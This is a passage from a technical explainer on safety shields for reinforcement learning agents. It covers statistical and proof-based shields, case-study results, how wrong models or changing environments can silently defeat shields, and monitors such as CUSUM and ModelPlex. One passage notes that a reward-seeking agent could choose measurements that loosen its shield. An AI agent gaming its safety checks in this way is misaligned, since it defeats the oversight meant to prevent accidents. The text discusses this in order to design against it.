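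The program represents each prediction as an ellipsoid around the expected state. The ellipsoid grows with random disturbances, sensor noise and lack of data. A linear backup policy lets the program calculate these ellipsoids with formulas instead of simulating many futures. For a tolerance of one in ten thousand and 99% confidence, simulation would take about 46,000 violation-free samples per check. During training, the agent's experience updates the Gaussian process model. The agent improves its policy mostly on short simulated runs inside that model, where mistakes do no harm.

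Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if each check fails with a probability of at most its tolerance εₜ, the chance of a violation during a run is at most the sum of the tolerances. With a tolerance of one in ten thousand per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90%. A second theorem shows that the checks meet their tolerances if the system is Lipschitz continuous, the model's uncertainty is realistic and the true distributions are close to normal. The way the program sizes the ellipsoids is a weak point, because εₜ then limits only the chance of crossing one flat boundary at one predicted step. With four boundaries and 20 steps, the chance of crossing any boundary at any step could be up to 80 times εₜ.

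In ten simulated tasks, with five runs each, the shielded agents were safe in every test at the end of training. They earned or tied for the highest reward among the perfectly safe methods in seven tasks, although two of the competing methods knew the exact dynamics. But in one cart-and-pole task, their reward was 30.7, compared with 65.1 for the better of the two methods that knew the dynamics. A method without a shield earned 171.0 in that task but was safe only 81% of the time.

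Some agents still violated safety early in training, before the model was well calibrated. The theorem does not cover this period, when the agent collects its first data from the real environment. In the most complex task, a hopping robot with 11 observed variables, the backup policy took over at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The robot still stayed upright and collected the full reward for doing so.

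### When the smoothness constant or the prior is wrong

If B is larger than necessary, the shield is just more conservative, but if B is too small, the intervals can exclude transitions that actually happen. In the corridor, a program using B = 1 calculates that advancing from 6 ends no further than 7.49. If the true norm is 3, the agent could land at 8.30 and fall, yet the program would still report the move as safe. This does not contradict the theorems, because they assume that B is at least the true norm.

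Samples can show that B is too small. If the sample at 4 had been 0.6 instead of 0.2, the norm would have to be at least 1.2, which rules out B = 1. But no finite set of samples can show that B is large enough, because the function may bend sharply where nobody has sampled it, for example because of a wet patch between 5.5 and 6.

A wrong length scale has a similar effect. Setting l to 4 instead of 2 lowers the standard deviation at 6 from 0.40 to 0.24 without any new data. Goodall and Belardinelli choose the length scales that best fit the samples, so the model's standard deviations are also estimates. Samples from a long smooth stretch of floor can make the standard deviation too small for a rougher stretch that hasn't been sampled.

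Deep kernels can also create aliasing, where the neural network gives two states the same features and the regression therefore predicts the same outcome for both. If their true outcomes differ, the kernel cannot represent the true function, and no value of B makes the error bound valid. Training the network on the same samples as the regression makes this mistake harder to notice, because the features fit those samples best.

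Feng and colleagues object to Gaussian process models because the models' safety guarantees depend on assumptions hidden in the kernel, which the researchers consider nearly impossible to validate by experiment. They prefer explicit limits with a physical meaning, such as how steep a railway track can be.

### From candidate models to ranges of parameters

Fulton and Platzer's method, a forerunner of this approach, discards candidate models once observations contradict them. Suppose a train has to stop before a signal, and a downhill slope adds an unknown constant φ to its acceleration. The candidates are φ = 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s². A sensor measures 0.62 with an error of at most 0.3, which rules out 0 and 1 and leaves only 0.5. But if the true value is 0.7, which was not a candidate, the shield now overestimates how quickly the train can slow down. If the sensor's error is normally distributed,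 it has no upper limit, so no measurement strictly contradicts any candidate.

Feng and colleagues replace the list with a range that covers every value between its ends, and they use statistics to narrow it. A human expert writes equations with unknown parameters, together with a rule for permitted actions that depends on the current bounds on those parameters. With a known track, the rule for the train would permit acceleration at rate A for one control cycle of length T if

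x + vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

Here x is the train's position, v its speed, B its braking rate and e the position of the signal. The condition requires enough room to accelerate for one cycle and then brake to a stop. If φ is unknown but at most φ̄, the rule replaces A with A + φ̄ and B with B − φ̄.

The expert also supplies an invariant, which describes the states from which the system can stay safe. For the train, it requires that the train can stop before the signal by braking at a rate of B − φ̄. The framework then generates proof obligations, which are statements that the expert must prove before the agent starts:

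- Every state in the invariant is safe.
- If the bounds are correct, any permitted action followed by one cycle of the physical system leads back into the invariant.
- At least one action is always available.
- Tighter bounds never remove a state from the invariant.
- Every rule for calculating a bound from measurements is valid.

The proof covers all parameter values within the bounds, so when the bounds change, the program only has to put the new numbers into the formula instead of computing a new shield. The fourth obligation means that new data can never change the shield's classification of a state from safe to unsafe.

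In Feng and colleagues' four case studies, the framework generated 32 proof obligations. A theorem prover could settle 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and they estimate that an experienced user would need less than an hour for each of the other five. But every new kind of system needs someone who can write its equations and invariant.

### Narrowing one parameter by hand

Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s, can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s², and chooses an action every second. The designer knows in advance only that φ is at most 1 m/s². Each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 0.3. From the average of n measurements, the program calculates the upper bound

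φ̄ = average + z · σ/√n

With z = 4.75, the chance that the true φ exceeds this bound is one in a million. If the average is 0.2, the shield becomes more permissive as follows:

| Measurements | Upper bound on φ | Guaranteed braking | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 m/s² | 1.00 m/s² | 263 m |
| 9 | 0.68 m/s² | 1.32 m/s² | 198 m |
| 100 | 0.34 m/s² | 1.66 m/s² | 158 m |
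| φ known exactly | 0.20 m/s² | 1.80 m/s² | 145 m |

At 180 metres from the signal, the shield blocks acceleration after nine measurements and permits it after a hundred. This calculation assumes that φ is the same everywhere.

For varying tracks, Feng and colleagues assume that the slope's effect f(x) changes by at most k per metre. Each measurement ωᵢ at position xᵢ then contributes to a bound at the current position x, with a weight λᵢ:

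f(x) ≤ Σ λᵢ · (ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ|) + z · σ · √(Σ λᵢ²)

The weights add up to 1. Using only the nearest measurement keeps the distance term small, but averaging many measurements reduces the noise. In one case study, k is 0.0025, so a measurement taken 100 metres away adds 0.25 m/s² to its part of the bound. The best balance depends on the track and the sensor.

### Inference as an action with a budget

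In this framework, the agent chooses how to move in each control cycle. It also chooses which measurements to combine and how much risk of a wrong bound to accept. The designer sets a budget for the total risk, such as one in a million. Each calculation uses up part of the budget, and the program skips any calculation that would exceed what remains. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing, but the agent can still act safely under the last ones.

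Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of a run violating safety is at most the initial budget if the real system obeys the equations and the measurement errors have the stated distribution. Every update draws on the same budget, so the total probability of error stays within it as the agent keeps learning. If training consists of many episodes, each with a new budget, the designer has to multiply the budget by the number of episodes to bound the probability of a violation during training.

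The agent must not use the measured values to choose which measurements to use. Suppose each of 20 measurements gives an upper bound with a 5% chance of being too low. If the agent always picks the lowest bound, the chance of an error is 64%. A reward-seeking agent has a reason to do this, since lower bounds permit faster driving. The framework therefore shows the agent where and when the measurements were taken, but hides their values until it has made its choice.

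The program also discards measurements after using them, because reusing them in later cycles could let the agent select data indirectly. A favourable measurement loosens the shield, which affects where the agent goes next, so the agent's later position contains information about that measurement. Using a measurement more than once within a single cycle does no harm.

### The case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the framework on simulated trains, a robot and an aircraft. They compared the adaptive shield with a fixed one and with no shield, using three training runs for each. The agents without an adaptive shield also received the inferred bounds as inputs, so any difference between the two shields comes from the actions they permit.

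| Task | Reward without shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Crashes in training without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one fixed hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Train, irregular tracks and precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Train, smooth tracks and noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

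Neither kind of shield allowed a crash during training or testing. The simulators followed the assumed equations, so these results test the method and its implementation, not whether the assumptions would hold for a real train. Shielding added less than 15% to the training time.

On the hill, whether adaptation helped depended on the inequality used to compute the bounds. The reward was 7.0 with Hoeffding's inequality but 5.4 with the looser Chebyshev inequality, which was no better than with the fixed shield.

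On varying tracks, the agent had to learn when to combine measurements. Combining them at every step worked well on irregular tracks with a precise sensor (9.6) but poorly on smooth tracks with a noisy one (6.4). Combining them every 20 steps scored 8.5 and 8.7, respectively. The agent that learned its own schedule scored 9.1 in both settings, so a designer did not need to choose the schedule for each track.

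The robot has to cross a river on a bridge that it can locate only when nearby with its lamp on. With a fixed shield it never crosses, because it is never certain enough of the bridge's position. With the adaptive shield, it learns to seek out the evidence that would loosen the shield by approaching the river, switching on the lamp and following the bank until it finds the bridge.

The aircraft has to determine whether an intruder follows the collision-avoidance rules. If the intruder does, a gentler manoeuvre is enough. Each of two independent signals wrongly identifies an intruder as compliant once in ten thousand cases. The allowed probability of error is one in ten million per episode, so the agent can't rely on a single signal. Both are wrong at once in only one in a hundred million cases, which is within the limit.

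Larger budgets sometimes led to crashes. On smooth tracks with a noisy sensor, agents with a budget of 10% per episode crashed an average of 124 times over at least 4,000 training episodes, which is within the 400 crashes the guarantee allows for that many episodes. A budget of 0.1% led to 0.3 crashes on average, and smaller budgets led to none. On the fixed hill, no agent crashed even with a budget of 100%, probably because Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the noise. The aircraft agent's reward rose from 6.0 with a budget of one in a billion to 10.1 with a budget of 10%, so a strict budget can greatly reduce performance.

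## How can a wrong model make a shield unsafe without warning?

A shield uses its model to judge whether an action is safe, so if the model is wrong, the shield can misjudge an action, and recomputing it from the same model will repeat the mistake. The safety proof remains valid, but it covers only environments that the model describes correctly. Nobody notices the error until an observation contradicts the model, and the first such observation may be an accident.

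### The corridor after a mistaken deletion

Suppose the agent slips on 1% of its advances. The program has split {6,7} and, after a hundred advances from 6 without a slip, has deleted the transition from {6} to the hole. No number of clean trials can justify that deletion. The list for "advance" at 6 now contains only {7}, so the shield permits the move. A verification program would calculate the risk of advancing from 6 and then retreating as exactly 0.

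Every clean advance is consistent with this model. An agent that advances from 6 once per episode falls after about 100 episodes on average, and that fall is the first observation at 6 that contradicts the model.

A slip elsewhere could give a harmless warning. If the floor is equally slippery everywhere, an agent that walks from 0 to 7 can slip at seven positions, and only a slip from 6 ends in the hole. Its first slip is therefore harmless about 86% of the time. But a program that records only abstract states misses this warning. A slip from 3 to 5 takes the agent from {2,3} to {4,5}, and so does an ordinary step from 3 to 4. Every slip from positions 0 to 5 looks like a transition already in the model. To detect one, the program has to record exact positions and compare them with the finer prediction that "advance" moves the agent exactly one position.

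### Errors that show and errors that don't

If slips never happen but the model still includes them, the needless block at 6 shows up in the training log as lost reward and frequent interventions, which give the designer a reason to look for an error. A mistaken deletion raises the reward and stops the interventions, just as a correct one would.

A low intervention rate is weak evidence that a shield's model is right. In the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, shields with optimistic estimates let almost every action pass, so they seldom needed their fallback, even before the first update, when the program had no data.

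| Error | Effect on the shield | Visible symptom | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing transition | Permits too much if the transition leaves the winning region | An unlisted transition, perhaps an accident | Compare each step with the model's list |
| Pooled states with different risks | Permits too much at the riskier members, may block too much at the others | Accidents cluster at certain members | Record concrete states and compare the members |
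| Overconfident estimate | Permits too much if the estimated risk is too low, blocks too much if it is too high | More accidents than predicted, or lost reward | Compare predictions with the frequencies in new data |
| False assumption, such as too small a smoothness constant | Usually permits too much | Often none until an observation contradicts it | Collect data where the assumption is most likely to fail |
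| Changed environment | Either | Recent outcomes differ from older ones | Change detection |

If the sensors are right, observing a single transition that the model doesn't list shows that the model is incomplete. Detecting a wrong probability takes repeated observations, so if the model has the probability of an accident wrong, several accidents have to happen before the error can be detected.

Assumptions about the sensors can also be wrong. If a sensor sometimes reads 6 when the agent is at 7, the shield can permit a fatal advance even with a perfect model of the floor. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) proves that each action its shield permits is, with probability at least β, one that a shield with perfect perception would also permit. The theorem applies if the true probabilities of perception errors lie in the set the designer assumed.

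The resulting lower bound on the probability of staying safe for H steps is (βγ)^H, where γ is the lowest probability that such an action keeps the system in its safe set for one more step. With βγ = 99%, this guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe for 100 steps. The paper compares the bound with measured safety in simulated runs and notes that the bound can become vacuous while measured safety remains high. A shield with a weak guarantee may therefore still be working well. Even a strong guarantee doesn't show that the assumption about the sensors is true.

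### When the environment changes

Suppose the agent has advanced 10,000 times from 6 and slipped 100 times. With Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% interval for the slip rate extends to 2.4%, so a shield with a 5% threshold permits the move. Then a leak makes the floor wetter and the slip rate rises to 10%. If the program keeps averaging over all its data, the upper end of the interval passes 5% only after about 4,700 more advances and 470 falls. A shield that uses the point estimate blocks the move only after about 8,000 more advances and 800 falls.

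The stated confidence cannot be relied on here, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. Suilen and colleagues left such intervals out of their experiment with a changing environment because, they wrote, the guarantees "lose all meaning" once the distribution changes.

Linearly updated intervals can widen when new data conflict with them, but after a long period without conflicting data, their ability to adapt comes almost entirely from capping the prior strengths. Without a cap, the ten thousand trials raise the two strengths from 5 and 10 to 10,005 and 10,010, so switching to the smaller one hardly widens the interval. If the next 100 advances include 10 slips, the upper end rises only from 1.10% to 1.19%. With both strengths capped at 100, the same 10 slips raise it to 5.5%, and the shield blocks the action.

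Suilen and colleagues describe the cap as trading some convergence for adaptability, and the forgetting factor λ of Pranger and colleagues does the same. With λ = 0.99, an estimate rests on the equivalent of about 100 observations. If the true risk of an action stays at 8% and the agent keeps trying it, the estimate is below 5% about one time in twenty, no matter how much data the agent collects. With plain counting, such errors disappear as the data grow. Pranger and colleagues note that forgetting hinders convergence unless λ approaches 1 over time. But as λ approaches 1, the program again stops responding to change.

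In the traffic experiment, the several values of λ tested made only minor differences. Waiting times fell slightly sooner with larger values, which mean slower forgetting, so the experiment doesn't show that fast forgetting helps. The penalty for interventions mattered more than λ.

A shield's guarantee can still hold in a changing environment if the designer's assumed limit on the speed of change is correct. Suppose the slip rate can move by at most one percentage point per 1,000 advances, and the program estimates it from only the last N advances. A larger N reduces the random error, but it also makes the average lag further behind the current rate, by up to N/2,000 percentage points. With Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, the two errors add up to least at N ≈ 2,600, where they total about 4 percentage points, and including older data would not reduce this margin. A shield with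 a 5% threshold can then permit the move only if the agent slipped on no more than about 1% of those advances.

### When the environment makes an unlisted transition

In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the agent wins if the environment behaves in a way the model does not allow, because the shield has to work only in environments that match the model. If a transition missing from the model occurs at run time, the shield therefore enters what they call a paradise state and permits every action from then on.

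Suppose the shield uses the corridor's original table of pairs and the agent slides three positions, from 1 to 4. The table doesn't list {4,5} as a successor of {0,1}, so the shield enters the paradise state. It then permits the agent to advance even from 7, although the table lists the hole there. A shield that looked up the agent's position again at each step would keep blocking "advance" in {6,7}, but it would still permit the move at 5, where another slide of three positions ends in the hole. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also warns that a shielded agent may violate its specification if the model's graph differs from the true one.

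Designers can choose a better response than permitting everything. An alarm takes the least computation, because a program can detect the paradise state without any extra. But an alarm helps only if the first unlisted transition is harmless and somebody stops the agent before the next one.

A backup controller can act immediately. In the corridor, it could retreat to 0 and stay there. This works if the controller's safety doesn't depend on the faulty part of the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which concerns checks on running control systems, calls a failed check recoverable by fallback if the actions that led to it have no permanent physical effect. For example, a program can discard a wrong control decision before it reaches the motors, but it can't undo a slide that has already happened.

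Returning to the older, coarser model removes mistakes that refinement introduced. If the program wrongly deleted the slip, restoring the original table blocks "advance" at 6 again and allows for slips of two positions. The original table doesn't allow for the slide of three, so once that slide has been observed, the older model also needs a new transition.

The older shield may also offer no safe action in the agent's current state. Suppose the refined model lists "retreat" at 6 but the older model doesn't. An agent that relied on the refined model to reach 6 would be outside the older model's winning region when the program switched back. The older model is therefore the better choice when it accounts for the surprising transition and the agent is still in the older model's winning region. Otherwise, the backup controller should take over while the program repairs the model.

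### Testing recent transitions against the model

Pranger and colleagues suggest a statistical test for each state-action pair, to check whether recent transitions still fit the model. Their traffic model has up to 33,000 pairs, and there isn't enough recent data to test each one. Even with enough data, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 1,650 false alarms per round. They therefore propose monitoring a few averages instead, such as the number of cars waiting in each lane, using CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method E. S. Page published in 1954.

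CUSUM keeps a running score that rises with surprising observations and falls with expected ones, but never below zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. To detect a rise in the slip rate from 1% to 10%, a program can add 24 points for each slip and subtract 1 for each clean advance. These weights reflect how much more likely each outcome is under one rate than under the other. With a threshold of 25, two slips within 24 advances trigger the alarm. A threshold of 49 requires at least three slips close together. The average number of advances before an alarm is then:

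| Threshold | Slip rate still 1% (false alarm) | Slip rate now 2% | Slip rate now 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 570 | 180 | 21 |
| 49 | 4,100 | 660 | 34 |

With the higher threshold, the program detects the rise to 10% after about three slips, compared with hundreds when it averages over all its data. It detects a rise to 2% after about 13 slips. If the program monitors only position 6, each of these slips is a fall. Monitoring positions 0 to 5 causes no falls, but it detects the change only if the whole floor gets wetter. If the floor at 6 dries out while the shield blocks "advance" there, the program has no observations to test.

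Pranger and colleagues proposed CUSUM mainly to save computing time by rebuilding the model only after a change, but they reported no results for it.

### Monitors derived from a proof

ModelPlex derives runtime checks from a verified model of a hybrid system, which combines continuous physical motion with discrete control decisions. It produces a formula relating the measurements before a step to those after it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* explains that a step passes if the formula is true for both sets of measurements. ModelPlex also provides a proof that the formula preserves the model's safety, so the runtime checks test the conditions that the safety proof relies on.

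For the train in the previous section, the formula would limit how fast it can gain speed. Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s and accelerates at 1 m/s² for one second, and that under the shield's model the slope adds at most 0.68 m/s². Its speed should then be at most 21.68 m/s. If the slope really adds 0.9 m/s², the speed reaches 21.9 m/s and the check fails. The check can fail kilometres before the signal, so the monitor can expose the false bound without an accident. The formula has to allow for measurement errors, which can hide a small violation.

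This kind of monitor checks whether a step is possible under the model, not how often it happens. If the corridor's model allows slips, no single slip contradicts it, so the monitor won't detect a rise in the slip rate from 1% to 10%. It also checks the motion only after it has happened. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex formulas use exact real arithmetic, which a computer can't execute directly without error. A separate tool, VeriPhy, turns them into verified executable programs.

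### Shields built on learned world models

When an agent sees only camera images, people may be unable to supply the states or equations a monitor would check. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, built a shield on Dreamer, a learner that compresses its observations into a "latent" state and trains neural networks to predict how that state changes. They added a network that predicts whether a latent state is unsafe. Before each action, the shield simulates several futures inside this learned model. If the share of unsafe futures exceeds a threshold, the shield looks for another action. If it finds no safe one, the agent acts at random.

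Such a shield can be wrong because it mispredicts the dynamics, misjudges which states are unsafe, or samples too few futures. Even if the networks are perfect, an action with a 10% risk has a 12% chance of producing no unsafe future in 20 samples. He and colleagues state that safety in the real environment is not guaranteed and depends on how faithfully the model captures the dynamics.

They compared the latent shield with no shield and with bounded prescience shielding, which looks ahead in the simulator itself. The table gives the mean number of violations during training, over five runs:

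| Task | No shield | Latent shield | Simulator-based shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid with unsafe squares | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Randomly generated grids | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Driving towards a cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Same, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 |

In the grids, where moves are deterministic, looking ahead in the true simulator prevented every violation. The latent shield allowed some, partly because its learned model had errors and partly because He and colleagues introduced the shield gradually. They did so because an untrained network can label every state unsafe, which prevents the exploration that would correct it. After training, the latent shield reduced violations per test episode from 2.25 to 0.30 in the fixed grid and from 33.7 to 4.5 in the random ones.

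Protection during training can also make a learned model worse. He and colleagues found that the agent with the simulator-based shield learned a less accurate model than the agent with the latent shield. One explanation they offer is that the agent with the simulator-based shield never entered unsafe states and so had difficulty representing them. A program that learned only from such protected data would be least reliable at predicting unsafe states, which a shield must predict to prevent them.

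Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to DreamerV3, a later version of the same learner. Their shield samples 512 futures of 15 steps and uses another network to estimate the danger up to step 30. It permits an action if at least 99% of the futures are safe. The required level is 90%, so this leaves a margin of 9 percentage points for error. Otherwise, a backup policy acts. The agent learns this policy inside the same world model, so an error in that model can affect both the safety check and the backup policy.

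Under the paper's theorem, the safety estimate is accurate to within the allowance if the learned model is accurate enough in every state. For 30 steps, the model's predicted probability of any event in the next step must be within 0.3 percentage points of the true probability. Even then, the theorem's formula gives only about 75% confidence in a single check with 512 samples.

Goodall and Belardinelli also calculate how much data ensures this accuracy for models that count transitions. In the corridor, their formula requires more than two million trials of each action in each state. For neural networks, they show that DreamerV3's training reduces an upper bound on the model's error, but not how large the error is after a given amount of data.

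The shield was tested on five Atari games, with ten million steps per agent. The penalty method in the table automatically adjusts its penalty for violations.

| Game | Violations without shield | With penalty | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
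| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The reduction ranges from 21% in Enduro to 97% in KungFuMaster. Each agent trained only once per game, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In Enduro, two older learners without a world model or a shield had 108,000 and 129,012 violations, both fewer than the shielded agent.

The Enduro count amounts to violations on 1.3% of all steps. If the violations were evenly spread, a third of all 30-step stretches would contain at least one, although the shield was meant to keep that risk below 10%. The true share is lower if violations come in clusters, and the count includes early training, when, as Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge, there are few guarantees. Still, the shield's 99% estimates clearly could not replace a count of real violations.

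### Tests in environments that differ from the model

Most tests of learned shields keep the environment fixed. Brorholt and colleagues (2026) state this as an assumption, so their results don't show how an adaptive shield performs when the environment drifts. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) report that their shield for grid worlds is robust to differences between simulation and reality without further training. The shield predicts a few safe steps ahead to choose among safe actions. They also claim hard safety guarantees, but these hold in a changed environment only if the safety model still covers all of its transitions.

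*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tests a mismatch more directly. Its shield infers hidden properties of the dynamics while the agent acts, then filters actions with conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to set a margin around new predictions. In simulated environments outside the range of the training data, agents with this shield consistently violated safety constraints less often than baseline agents and earned comparable rewards.

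The method needs a dataset collected in advance, and its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the designer measures the cost of violations. Standard conformal prediction also assumes that new errors resemble past ones, which may not hold after a sudden change. The paper bounds the average rate of violations in terms of the learned dynamics model's error, so a designer must know the model's error in a changed environment to use the bound there.
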